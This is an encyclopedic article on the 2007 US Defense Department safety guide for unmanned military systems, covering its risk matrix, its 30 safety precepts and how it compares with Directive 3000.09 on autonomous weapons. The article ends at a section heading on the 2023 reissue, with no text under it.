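# The 2007 US Defense Department safety guide for unmanned systems and its safety precepts

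## System safety and the origins of the 2007 guide

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) is a non-binding set of 30 general safety rules for military drones, ground robots and other unmanned systems, including armed ones. The office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, which then oversaw how the Pentagon developed and bought equipment, issued the guide in July 2007, though it is dated 27 June. Each rule, called a precept, sets a safety goal and leaves the engineering solution open. Six precepts are for managers of acquisition programs, five for operators and nineteen for designers. The department published an updated edition, the *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*, in 2021.

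The 2007 guide builds on system safety, a discipline the US military already applied to all its equipment, and examines what changes when nobody is aboard. It does not propose a new theory of machine autonomy.

### System safety as it stood in 2007

The system safety standard in force at the time was the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), or MIL-STD-882D. Two of its terms recur throughout the guide. A hazard is a real or potential condition that can cause injury, death, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A mishap is an unplanned event that does cause such harm. Because a mishap must be unplanned, a robot that kills an enemy soldier on command has not had one, while a robot that shoots one of its own side has. The aim is to reduce mishap risk to an acceptable level, not to zero, within the limits of military effectiveness, time and cost.

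The work follows a fixed order. A program first writes down its approach. Engineers then look for hazards in the hardware, software, environment and intended use, drawing in part on records of past accidents. They rate each hazard by how severe the resulting mishap could be and how likely it is. They then look for ways to reduce the risk and check by test or analysis that the reductions work. A named official accepts the remaining risk in writing, and the program keeps a log of hazards for the life of the system.

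An armed ground robot is one example. On a crewed vehicle, the gunner can look at the gun mount to see whether its mechanical safety is on. The guide's drafters noted that moving the same mount to an unmanned platform removes this check. If a robot returns from patrol with its gun live and nobody nearby can tell, the gun could fire while a soldier is unloading it.

Severity comes first. The standard has four suggested categories, and anything that could kill belongs in the highest, "catastrophic", along with permanent total disability and losses above $1 million. Next comes probability, in five levels, over the life of a single robot. The two ratings meet in an example matrix, where 1 is the worst value and 20 the mildest:

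| Probability over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (above 1 in 10) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | 4 | 6 | 11 | 18 |
| Remote (1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000) | 8 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| Improbable (below 1 in 1,000,000) | 12 | 15 | 17 | 20 |

If the engineers judge the unloading accident "occasional", its value is 4. In the example scheme, values 1 to 5 are high risks, which only the acquisition executive of the military service concerned can accept. Values 6 to 9 are serious risks, which the program executive officer, one level down, can accept. Values 10 to 17 are medium risks, which the program manager can accept.

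Before anyone signs, the team has to try to lower the risk, and the standard fixes the order in which it considers the options. This is the order of precedence:

1. Design the hazard out, or choose a design that reduces the risk. The team might pick a gun that cannot fire without electrical power and wire the robot so that it can drive home with the gun dead.
2. Add a safety device, such as a block that holds the firing mechanism whenever the robot is out of its combat mode.
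3. Add a warning, such as a lamp on the mount that shows from a distance whether the gun can fire.
4. Write procedures and train people, for instance to approach only from behind.

The ranking makes sense because a circuit with no power still protects a tired soldier who has forgotten the drill. Program managers are to avoid relying on warnings or written cautions alone for catastrophic and critical hazards, the two highest severity categories.

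If these measures reduce the probability to "remote", the value becomes 8 and the program executive officer has to accept the risk. At "improbable" the value is 12, and the program manager can accept it. The risk rating goes no lower because the gun can still kill, and in this matrix a catastrophic hazard never reaches the "low" band, however unlikely it becomes. Fleet size also matters. A one-in-a-thousand chance per robot, across a thousand robots, comes to one expected accident, so the standard advised programs to settle the expected size of the fleet before rating any hazard.

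Some program managers put stricter conditions in their contracts, and the standard provides model wording for these. For safety-critical command and control, a design is unacceptable if two independent failures or human errors could together cause a catastrophic or critical mishap, but acceptable if such a mishap would require three. For example, a loose wire and one operator error should not together be enough to fire the robot's gun.

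The weak point of this method is the probability column. The standard acknowledges that a numerical estimate is generally impossible early in design, and suggests a qualitative one based on the safety history of similar systems. For armed robots in the mid-2000s, there was presumably little such history.

### Why the Department wanted a guide

The military had 15 unmanned ground systems in 2002, 162 in 2004 and about 4,000 in 2006, according to *Unmanned Systems* (2006), a briefing by Schaeffer, then the Pentagon's director of systems engineering. The last figure is rough, since the subtotals on his slide add up to 5,453. Yearly spending on ground systems rose from $1 million to $89 million over the same period. The number of unmanned aircraft rose from 167 to 2,962, most of them weighing under ten pounds.

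Safety work had not kept up. According to the guide, many current systems had begun as prototypes, and commanders valued them so much that the military rushed them to the field "without the benefit of an effective safety program". The guide gives no count and names no systems, so the remark is best read as the view of people whose job was to review such systems.

The Pentagon-wide effort began when the board of directors of Future Combat Systems, the Army's large modernization program of the time, asked whether proper procedures existed to keep armed unmanned systems safe when several services fought side by side. Schaeffer reported that a task force looking into the matter had found "technical pockets of activity but no central leadership", and that the aircraft community was further along than the land and sea communities. Cost was also a factor. Elizabeth Rodriguez-Johnson, the special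 assistant for safety in Schaeffer's office, told Erwin in *No accidents*, a news article on the guide's publication, that each service had its own safety standards. A system shared by the Army and the Air Force therefore had to pass two separate evaluations.

An engineering reason underlay these administrative ones. In a crewed system, a person on the spot is often the last defense against a failure. The Department of Defense's drafters gave the example of a weapon on its way to a target that is no longer hostile. A human might notice the change and hold fire, but an unmanned system might not. The drafters also pointed to less obvious hazards. A robot sent into an unknown area can come back contaminated and endanger the people who retrieve it. Designers who expect few people near the machine may also use parts that are dangerous to stand beside, such as high-powered radio emitters.

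### Who wrote it, and what force it had

Two status briefings from the Navy's office for weapons safety are the main record of the drafting: one by Kratovil (2006), in *Safety of Unmanned Systems*, and a later one, from early 2008, by Demmick, in *Safety of Unmanned Systems*. According to both, the coordinator of the Joint Robotics Program, a Pentagon program for ground robots, asked the Navy in fiscal year 2005 for common safety guidance and a first set of precepts. The Navy presented its results at the International System Safety Conference in 2005. (Years afterwards, Demmick (2015), in *Advancing System Safety Precepts for Unmanned Systems*, put the original request at "circa 2003". The earlier briefings agree with each other and stand closer to the events, so their date seems the safer one.)

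In October 2005 the Navy team briefed a task force of the Defense Safety Oversight Council, a Pentagon body concerned with preventing accidents. The task force, which Schaeffer chaired, widened the job from ground robots to include unmanned systems in the air and at sea. It asked for "guidance vice direction", which in military usage means guidance instead of orders. Three workshops followed in 2006. The first drew 300 people to Huntsville, Alabama, in March, and the other two met in Crystal City, Virginia, in May and June. Six workgroups covered precept development, weapons control, situational awareness, command and control, states and modes, and definitions.

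Kratovil put the number of technical experts at about 60, and Demmick at about 80. The guide's own appendix lists 78 names, which is closer to Demmick's figure. It labels 28 of them as from industry and one as from a university. The workgroup rosters include employees of iRobot and Foster-Miller, which made the military's PackBot and Talon robots. The manufacturers' involvement probably helped keep the precepts practical and may also have helped keep them general, though the record doesn't show who argued for what. The October 2006 draft had 35 precepts, and the final version has 30.

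The Under Secretary sent the guide to the service secretaries with a memorandum of 17 July 2007. Sources differ on how binding the guide was. Many precepts contain the word "shall", which normally marks a requirement in a military specification, but a note under each table of precepts says that here the word only reflects how concerned the safety community is. The preface encourages program managers to apply the precepts, but Rodriguez-Johnson told Erwin that joint programs would have to comply before the acquisition office approved them. According to Demmick, the memorandum made the precepts a "special interest item" in Pentagon reviews of the largest acquisition programs.

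These statements are consistent if a program could depart from a precept but had to expect questions about it. There is no mention of a penalty in Rodriguez-Johnson's remark or Demmick's summary. The firm obligation came from the Department's acquisition rules, which required every program to run a system safety effort with or without the guide. Demmick expected the guide to become a formal military handbook by the third quarter of 2008, as a way to get the services to adopt it as their own. In 2015 he was still working from the 2007 text.

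### From hazards to top level mishaps

To find out what the precepts had to cover, the workgroups went through the life of an unmanned system from concept to disposal and studied how the services meant to use such systems. The Department of Defense's guide lists the 18 typical safety concerns that resulted. Some apply to any weapon, such as inadvertent firing or injury to friendly troops. Others arise because no crew is aboard, such as loss of communications, a system in an unknown state, a system that returns to base in an unsafe condition, and the need for an emergency stop. The list also includes enemy jamming or takeover, which stretches system safety somewhat, since the field usually deals with accidents rather than deliberate attacks.

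The 2007 guide treats autonomy itself as a source of hazard. It describes autonomous systems as "inherently hazardous to humans" for reasons including unpredictable movement and hardware and software failures, and says that weapons increase the hazard.

A list of worries is hard to manage, because one bad outcome can have many unrelated causes. The workgroups therefore gathered hazards under nine outcomes, which they called top level mishaps:

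1. Unintended or abnormal movement of the system
2. Inadvertent firing or release of weapons
3. Engagement of, or firing upon, unintended targets
4. Damage to the system from its own weapon
5. Injury to personnel
6. Damage to equipment
7. Damage to the environment
8. Loss of the vehicle
9. Collision of the vehicle

The third shows how the scheme is useful. A robot might fire on the wrong target because its software confuses friend with foe, because the operator cannot see the scene clearly, or because an enemy has broken into the control link. Different engineers would normally handle these three problems, and each might look tolerable alone. Grouping them under one heading lets a program manager see that they all lead to the same fatal outcome. The group takes the severity of its worst member, so milder causes do not obscure a lethal one.

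The guide states that every hazard falls within a particular top level mishap, but some of the nine are events, such as a collision, and others are kinds of harm, such as an injury. A robot that runs over a soldier therefore belongs under at least two. The guide is also inconsistent about the term "top level". In the main text it does not necessarily imply any particular importance for safety, but in the glossary it does. These problems matter little in a checklist, and the guide tells programs to expect to add outcomes of their own. They would matter more to anyone counting accidents by category.

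### What counts as an unmanned system

The guide covers electro-mechanical systems that can exert their own power to carry out a mission. Its glossary lists three "common characteristics" of these systems: they have no human operator aboard; they are "manned systems that can be fully or partially operated in an autonomous mode"; and they are designed to return or be recoverable. No system can have both of the first two characteristics, so the guide presumably requires either one, together with the third. On that reading, the scope is wide enough to include crewed vehicles that can drive themselves, machines that never move, and the control station as well as the vehicle.

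The definition also explicitly excludes missiles, rockets and their submunitions, and artillery, and its third condition rules out anything not meant to be recovered. A drone that destroys itself at its target is therefore not an unmanned system under the guide, even if it picks the target by itself. Yet the glossary includes a standard military definition of an unmanned aerial vehicle, which can be "expendable or recoverable", so the same drone could meet that definition but not the guide's definition of an unmanned system. The main text also lists "unattended munitions" among its examples, though it is hard to see how a munition that works by exploding could be recovered after use. The glossary's version of the list has "unattended systems" instead.

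The guide does not explain why it excludes missiles. One likely reason is that they already had their own safety standards, several of which the guide lists as references. The definition distinguishes machines by whether they return from a mission, regardless of how much they decide for themselves. In his 2015 review of the guide, Demmick listed the definition first among the critical gaps because it no longer matched the Department's policy.

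## What the thirty precepts require

If a machine met the definition of an unmanned system, its program office was expected to work through the precepts. The guide numbers them in three series: programmatic safety precepts (PSPs) for managers, operational safety precepts (OSPs) for users and design safety precepts (DSPs) for engineers. Numbers such as PSP-1 and DSP-2 refer to the 2007 edition, and the 2021 edition has its own numbering.

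### The arrangement of the precepts

Most precepts are a single sentence, but an appendix has a table for each one with five entries. The first two are the precept's scope and the rationale for it. The third gives examples, some of them real accidents. The fourth, "detailed considerations," suggests how to comply, often in language that a program can copy into a specification. The fifth lists any existing policy on the subject.

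An asterisk marks the 22 of the 30 precepts that also apply to crewed systems. The other eight are PSP-5, OSP-1, OSP-2, OSP-3, DSP-2, DSP-3, DSP-16 and DSP-17. This fits Demmick's 2008 presentation, in which he answered "No" on a slide to the question of whether the drafters were creating another set of safety requirements.

The programmatic precepts are mostly routine good practice. A program office should run a system safety program under MIL-STD-882 (PSP-1), set common safety rules for the programs it oversees (PSP-2), cover every phase of a system's life (PSP-4), meet current design standards (PSP-6) and account for any departure from the precepts at each formal review (PSP-5). PSP-3 is more specific and requires a safety assessment of every off-the-shelf or reused part in the new system, however well the part worked in the old one. The example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed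 itself 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996. In software reused from Ariane 4, a number was too large for the space allotted to it, and the resulting error led the flight computer to swing the engine nozzles to their limit.

Among the operational precepts, OSP-1 requires whoever controls the system to have adequate information about the mission. OSP-3 requires a check of the system's state before each task, OSP-4 requires crews to load or energize weapons as late as possible, and OSP-5 restricts operation and maintenance to trained and authorized people.

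Several design precepts deal with weapons. Designers should isolate weapons from power until as late as practical (DSP-4), keep the system from shooting itself (DSP-5), prevent weapons from firing without a command (DSP-6) and show which weapon is about to fire (DSP-13), so that an operator who wants to release smoke does not fire a machine gun by mistake. Others limit hazardous materials (DSP-11) and people's exposure to the machine's own hazards (DSP-12), or call for safe recovery (DSP-17). DSP-18 and DSP-19 cover test ranges and operations alongside other forces. DSP-1 restates the general aim of minimizing mishap risk. Under DSP-3, designers should provide enough information and control for safe operation.

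DSP-16 calls for contingency plans for critical failures, and one of its examples describes a poor plan. When the steering cable of an unmanned boat snapped, the boat went into its preset safe state, which was to spin until it ran out of gas. The guide mentions a remote shut-off switch as an alternative.

### Safe states and changes of mode

Under OSP-2, everyone must treat an unmanned system as unsafe until someone can verify that it is in a safe state. A soldier who finds a robot sitting quietly at the gate cannot assume it is safe, because it may have been out of sight for hours and may have picked up an unexploded shell. The Department of Defense's considerations therefore call for exclusion zones around the machine and training for its operators and everyone else who might come across it.

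A mode is a segment of the mission, such as training, maintenance or normal operation, and a state is a condition within it, such as armed or unarmed. A state is safe if its risk is acceptable for the current mode and environment. Armed weapons, for example, are safe during an attack ("except to the enemy", the drafters added) but unsafe in storage.

DSP-7 requires the system to start up in the intended state, change modes and states safely and verifiably, and block hazardous combinations of them. At power-up, for instance, the propulsion and weapons should be off. A system leaving training mode should clear its memory so that imaginary targets from the exercise don't remain in the weapon control system during real operation.

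The system should be in a verifiable safe state before it changes mode, except when it changes to a "safer" mode. The exception is sensible, since a faulty sensor should not keep a gun armed. The standard of proof is modest, however, because "verifiably" may mean only that the system's logic requires an interlock to be satisfied before it proceeds. A consideration under DSP-3 helps by adding that the system should report its actual status as well as the commanded status, since an indicator that turns green because the operator pressed "safe" does not prove that the gun is safe.

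### Valid commands, aborts and leftover code

DSP-2 requires a system to carry out only valid commands from its authorized entity, meaning whoever or whatever has permission to direct it. The drafters called this precept foundational, and the other precepts assume that the design already meets it. A command is valid if it passes three tests:

1. It comes from an authorized entity.
2. It arrives exactly as sent.
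3. The system can execute it, which the considerations explain as being able to perform it in the current mode.

An order to arm a weapon during maintenance should fail the third test. The first test failed in a trial with two ground robots and two control stations. The controller of one robot logged in to the other and drove it, although the second controller had never handed it over. The guide attributes this to ineffective validation of the authorized entity. Under DSP-3, the guide describes what appears to be the same trial, but with a different fault. A controller was sending authorized commands to the first robot while unknowingly watching video from the second.

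DSP-8 requires a way for an authorized entity to abort an operation and return the system to a safe state, "if possible". The simplest example is a kill switch that stops a vehicle about to hit a soldier. The program has to decide which functions an operator can abort, and the designers have to consider commands that arrive late or out of order. For tests and training, they should consider giving several people the power to stop the firing. The precept needs the words "if possible" because no one can recall a bullet, and an aircraft cannot simply stop. It also offers little protection once the link is down, because an abort command cannot reach the machine.

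DSP-9 limits safety-critical software to functions that the system needs and its designers intended, because leftover code may run by accident. It calls for removing "dead" code, which has no intended use in the system. It allows "deactivated" code, such as routines for monitoring flight tests, to stay, and the guide warns that removing it means testing the software again. The guide's example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with software reused from earlier models, which gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The Ariane 5 rocket is arguably a better example, because the module that failed was meant to align the navigation system on the launch pad and had no purpose in flight.

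### A drone that loses its link

An example under DSP-14 brings most of these rules together. An armed drone has instructions to return to base if it loses its command link. When the link drops, its weapons are energized and it has a command to fire. The drone regains contact on its way back. The guide asks what state the weapons are in and whether the drone will now carry out the command. It answers that the drone and its weapons "should default to an expected state", but does not specify that state.

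DSP-14 requires the system to go to a "pre-determined and expected state and mode" after an unexpected loss or corruption of the link, but it also doesn't specify which one. "Pre-determined" means that the state and mode are in the plan, and "expected" means that the program intends that part of the plan to apply. The precept requires predictability, so even a crash in a safe zone can qualify. Designers have to use the other precepts to decide which state and mode to choose.

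When the link drops, the drone should switch from its attack mode to a return mode. Flying back to a friendly base with live weapons is surely one of the hazardous combinations that DSP-7 rules out, so the design should also cut power to the weapons. When the link is restored, the old command to fire passes the first two tests of validity because it came from an authorized operator and arrived intact, but it fails the third because the drone cannot fire in return mode. After landing, the ground crew should treat the drone as armed until they verify that it is not.

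This result depends on the change of mode. If the designers had left the drone in attack mode with its weapons live, the old command would have passed all three tests, because the definition of a valid command contains no time limit. Time limits appear only in the detailed considerations, under which designers "must consider" limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid and should consider an expiry time for commands to arm and fire. An expiry time would also deal with a worse case, in which commands to arm and fire both wait in a queue and arrive in the right order once contact resumes.

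Something similar had already happened with a less dangerous command. Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, described a mission in which the Army damaged two Shadow drones. The first drone's automatic landing system failed. Its crew sent a command to kill the engine, but the drone's damaged antenna did not receive it, and the ground station's software kept waiting for an acknowledgment. The crew then used the same station to take over a second Shadow that was coming in to land. The pending engine-kill command went to the second drone, which crashed.

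Williams lists two causes: the crew had not completed the checklist, and the display did not clearly show that the command was pending. The command was valid under the 2007 definition. An expiry time might have stopped it, as might following the DSP-6 consideration that each platform should respond only to commands containing its own identifier.

### Two messages to fire

DSP-15 allows a weapon to fire only after at least two independent, validated messages in the proper order, each resulting from a separate action by the authorized entity. In practice, the first message arms the weapon and the second fires it. A system must not fire on an arm message alone. If it has already selected a target, it still must not fire when the arm message arrives, because the order would be wrong.

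The precept's last sentence, "Both messages should not originate within the UMS launching platform," is ambiguous. It could mean that neither message may come from the platform, or only that they may not both come from it. The Department of Defense's examples favor the second reading. In one, a satellite-navigation check aboard the drone allows arming only inside a chosen area, and the command to fire comes from a different entity.

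Some invented numbers show why the messages have to be independent. Suppose that over one drone's life the chance of a spurious arm message is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a spurious fire message is the same. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million. Now suppose that 5% of the faults behind such messages cause both at once. The chance of both becomes

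0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.00005

or about 5 in 100,000, which is some 50 times worse. (The requirement for the right order would lower both figures somewhat.) Nearly all of the risk now comes from the shared faults. Making each kind of spurious message ten times rarer, with the shared portion still at 5%, would bring the chance down only to about 5 in a million. In the risk matrix of the time, the shared faults would move this catastrophic hazard from the edge of "improbable" into "remote", and a more senior official would have to accept it.

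This is the subject of DSP-10, under which designers should minimize single failures, and failures with a common cause, that produce high or serious risks. A common cause could be a shared power supply or one piece of software that generates both messages. The drafters gave the example of an armed system whose operator must take three independent actions to fire, so that an accidental shot would take three separate errors. They justified the precept by stating that MIL-STD-882 "requires two-fault tolerance", although they cited a passage from a section they had labeled non-mandatory.

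A person can also be a common cause, because DSP-15 requires separate actions but not separate people. An operator who mistakes a friendly vehicle for a hostile one can send both valid messages in the right order. The rule is a good defense against stray signals and slips of the hand, but it does very little against a mistaken belief about the target.

### When a valid command is a bad one

One of the guide's examples is a runway accident caused by a valid command, without any malfunction. A drone had just landed successfully. Unknown to its operator, the mission plan set a taxi speed of 130 knots for one waypoint. The drone accelerated, could not make the turn and ran off the runway. The guide attributes the error to automated planning software and to the plan's format, hexadecimal code that the operator could not interpret.

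The guide doesn't name the aircraft, but this is almost certainly the Global Hawk accident of 6 December 1999 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Williams and Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says* both give the speed as 155 knots, so the guide's figure of 130 is probably a mistake. The guide's wording closely resembles Williams's both here and in an example about a drone whose left and right controls seemed reversed as it flew toward its operator. The drafters may have used his report or a common source.

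According to Williams, the planning software inserted a speed of 155 knots whenever two successive waypoints differed in altitude by more than a set amount. Its developers had not expected this to happen between two points on the ground. *Innovative Development*, a RAND study of the test program, adds that the drone was following a secondary contingency plan whose taxi commands nobody had validated. The Air Force squadron helping with the tests was overworked, and its members said afterward that they had expected a breakdown in mission planning.

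Under one DSP-2 consideration, designers should make the system "challenge" commands that exceed its capabilities or violate safety protocol. This might have helped, but a system can challenge a command without refusing it. In another of the Department of Defense's examples, the controlling entity commands a robot to drive off a cliff, and the robot complies if its design defines that as a valid command, so a command can be "valid" without being wise. The case for complying is that a robot that overrules its operator is harder to predict, and a commander may have good reason to sacrifice a robot.

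An authorized command also need not come from a human. The glossary defines an authorized entity as "an individual operator or control element", and a control element can be a computer with decision-making capability. The drafters intended this, since they expected that, as autonomy increased, "control may be completely relinquished to the UMS". A machine can therefore issue a command, verify a safe state or abort an attack. This is hard to reconcile with OSP-5, which reserves operation for trained personnel. It also means that two messages could both come from software and still comply with DSP-15, as long as at least one originated outside the launching platform, for instance in another drone.

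DSP-15's third example is a Navy weapons system with a mode called AUTO-SPECIAL. Once someone has enabled this mode, the system detects aircraft or missiles, evaluates the threat, declares some of them targets, assigns weapons and manages the engagement until it has destroyed them, all without human input. The drafters did not explain how this fits a rule about two messages. Perhaps they counted enabling the mode as one action and the software's decision to fire as another. They may instead have meant the example as a warning, since the appendix's instructions allow examples to illustrate hazards, but the two examples before it both describe ways to comply.

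The drafters would presumably have replied that a safety guide should not be expected to meet such objections. They presented the 30 precepts as a minimum set that programs could adapt, add to or replace if they justified any departure. On this view, the guide accepts the military's plan for using a weapon and aims to keep that plan from causing accidents. The Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, addressed the separate question of who may decide to use force.

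That seems a fair account of the guide's purpose. However, DSP-15 does not guarantee human control over firing. A program could require a person to send the second message, but the 2007 precepts did not oblige it to.

### What existing policy already covered

After writing the precepts, the team behind the guide commissioned or carried out a separate study of how much of this was already policy. It involved interviews with officials and a review of more than 115 policies, instructions, standards and best-practice documents. The Department of Defense reported the results by precept:

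| Coverage in existing policy | PSP numbers | OSP numbers | DSP numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete in both Department and service policy | 1 | – | – |
| Complete in Department policy, partial in service policy | 4, 6 | – | 1 |
| Partial in both | 3 | – | 11, 12, 19 |
| Partial in service policy only | 2 | 1, 3, 5 | 7, 13, 14, 16, 18 |
| None | 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 15, 17 |
| Not compared | – | – | 3 |

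So twelve precepts had no basis in existing policy, including the rules on valid commands, aborts and the two messages needed to fire. That count is slightly high, since the appendix lists two Department documents that imply PSP-5. Engineers had also already considered some of the subjects marked "None". The entries for DSP-2 and DSP-15 refer designers to a NATO standard, and the entry for DSP-8 refers them to an American military standard.

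Eight of the twelve also apply to crewed systems, so for those eight, at least, the gap was not limited to unmanned systems. One likely explanation is that the services had left such matters to technical design standards and the habits of weapons engineers, and had never written them into general policy. Demmick's next steps included updating Department and service policy where appropriate. He also asked his audience to help find any policy documents the team had missed.

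## Directive 3000.09 and the evidence for the guide's influence

Five years after the guide came out, the Department of Defense adopted *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. Unlike the guide, this policy on autonomous weapons binds the whole department. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), no other country had yet announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons. The directive and the guide share several concerns, but the available documents do not show that the directive was based on the guide.

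### What the 2012 directive requires

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous one is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected, although it may track them, rank them and time the shot. A missile that homes in on a tank the operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that searches an area and picks a tank itself is autonomous.

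The directive covers crewed and uncrewed weapons, including guided munitions that choose their own targets, but not unarmed robots or mines. It therefore applies to a drone that picks a target and destroys itself on it, which the guide does not cover, but not to an unarmed supply robot, which the guide does.

Both kinds of weapon must be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". A commander who decides where and when to switch a weapon on has presumably exercised some judgment, and the department's reviewers must decide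 whether it is enough.

The military has to verify and validate the hardware and software (check that they meet their specification and suit their purpose) and test the weapon in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. Testers also look for unanticipated behavior that emerges in complex environments. When the software changes after the initial operational tests, they test again to check that the change has not weakened a critical safety feature, and they examine any new operating state it has created. The guide's drafters similarly warned that new software could reach a robot in the field, even over the internet, and cause failures when it changed mode. PSP-3 called for a safety assessment of upgrades, but the directive is more exact about the tests.

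Directive 3000.09 aims to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. Probability and consequ​ence are essentially the two ratings in the MIL-STD-882 risk matrix. An unintended engagement is a use of force that harms people or damages objects the operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. The directive defines "failure" broadly to include human error, jamming, spoofing and unanticipated situations as well as malfunctions, so a weapon can count as failing even when all its parts work.

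The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must generally approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Two uses are exempt from this senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons may defend crewed bases and platforms against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they do not select humans as targets, and autonomous weapons may use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment. Semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary acquisition process. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive everything in the senior review except the legal review.

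It is hard to tell how often the senior review takes place. Breaking Defense (2023) considered two explanations for a lack of reviewed weapons: no program had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. It found the Pentagon's latest statements more ambiguous. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

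### The guide and the directive compared

| Subject | 2007 guide | 2012 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Operator abort | An authorized entity can abort and return the system to a safe state, if possible (DSP-8) | Operators have clear procedures to deactivate functions; a weapon that cannot finish an engagement in the intended time stops or seeks human input |
| Lost communications | The system goes to a pre-determined and expected state and mode (DSP-14) | A semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform does not select and engage new targets by itself |
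| Unauthorized control | The system carries out only valid commands from authorized entities (DSP-2) | The design includes anti-tamper mechanisms and information security |
| Clear interfaces | The system provides the information and control needed for safe operation (DSP-3) | Trained operators can readily understand the interface and get traceable feedback on system status |
| Decision to fire | Two independent messages, which machines may send (DSP-15) | Appropriate human judgment, with senior review of most autonomous weapons |

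The two texts are most similar on interfaces. The guide is more detailed, and its drafters worried about misplaced trust. An operator who relies too heavily on a robot to tell friend from foe could cause a friendly-fire death, so the operator may need to know how reliable the robot's reports are. The directive addresses this through training, requiring the services to certify that operators have learned what a system can do and to make sure that commanders understand the limits of its autonomy.

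The guide and the directive both aim to prevent unauthorized control, but the guide gives more detail on how to do so, with checks on the sender, the message and the current mode. The directive leaves those details to the department's information security policy. It also requires testing against an enemy who changes tactics, which the precepts do not require.

The guide is arguably stronger than the directive on aborts, because DSP-8 applies to every unmanned system and covers driving as well as shooting. The directive guarantees that operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" only for supervised autonomous weapons, and only because that ability is part of their definition. An autonomous weapon without it is not forbidden but must go to senior review. The directive adds a rule that a weapon must stop or request input when it runs past the intended time. This rule can still help after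 the link is lost, when DSP-8 offers little protection.

DSP-14 and the directive address different risks in their rules on lost communications. Under DSP-14 alone, designers could plan for an armed drone to start hunting for its own targets when the link drops, since that state would be pre-determined and expected. Under the directive, such a drone would count as autonomous and would need senior approval. However, the directive's rule does not cover a target that a human has already selected. It would not prevent the shot in the guide's example of a drone flying home with an old command to fire, though the guide's advice to set an expiry time might.

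The largest difference is who may decide to fire. The guide's authorized entity can be a computer, while the directive defines an operator as a person and requires the people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon to do so with care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive also has a category for systems like the Navy's AUTO-SPECIAL mode, which the guide mentioned without saying when to use it. Such a system can skip the senior review if it defends a crewed ship and an operator can step in. However, the directive has no counterpart to the two-message rule, and approval by three senior officials does not prevent a stray signal from firing a gun.

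### Whether the guide shaped the directive

Neither the 2012 directive nor its 2023 successor cites the guide. The 2012 directive lists eight references, which also omit MIL-STD-882. A 2017 amendment, which the Department of Defense described as administrative, added neither document.

The guide's omission from the 2012 references proves little, because all eight are directives, instructions and a policy memorandum, and a non-binding engineering guide would not have fit among them. The omission in 2023 is stronger evidence. By then the list included a military standard, a procedural manual and an AI strategy, and the revised guide was 17 months old. The drafters cited MIL-STD-882E, the newer edition of the system safety standard, but not the guide on applying it to unmanned systems.

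Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the guide influenced the directive. The guide came from the office of the under secretary for acquisition, and the 2012 directive made the under secretary one of the three approving officials, with the main responsibility for safety and testing standards, so someone involved in drafting the directive may well have known the guide. The guide had also set out department-wide rules on aborts and valid commands when its own policy study found no existing ones.

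The directive's wording is only weak evidence that the guide influenced it. One of the guide's top level mishaps is "Engagement/Firing upon unintended targets", which resembles the directive's central term, "unintended engagement". But the guide's more distinctive terms, such as "authorized entity", "valid command" and "safe state", do not appear in the directive. If the drafters had worked closely from the guide, they would probably have kept some of these terms.

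A closer match appears in the directive's 2023 definition of "weapon system safety rules". It describes guidance for addressing safety issues that "present significant mishap risk", and the guide's 2007 definition of a safety precept uses almost the same phrase. The newer definition may have borrowed from the older one, or both may have drawn on a third text. Either way, the 2023 definition was written more than ten years after the original directive, so the match is not evidence of how the original was drafted.

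A common background explains the resemblances at least as well. Under several precepts, the guide refers designers to older weapon standards. It cites one on hand-emplaced munitions for aborts, and others on fuzes and rocket-motor ignition for the firing sequence. People with experience in weapon safety could have arrived at similar rules without reading the guide. This explanation is also an inference, since the 2012 directive cites none of those standards.

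So none of these documents shows that the guide shaped the directive. The drafters might be able to settle the question. An obvious person to ask is Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text and later published a commentary on its replacement (Scharre, 2023).

The directive's influence on the guide is documented. In 2015 Demmick listed the directive as one of four reasons to update the guide, along with technical progress, international discussion of lethal autonomous weapons and a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. He also cited the directive's standard of human judgment in criticizing the guide for letting machines take over any function. In 2016 he repeated the list and planned to keep the guidance consistent with related policies by working with the officials in charge of them. In the preface to the 2021 revision, the Department of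 Defense stated that the revision did not alter or supersede policy under the directive.

### The 2023 reissue and the order to rewrite it

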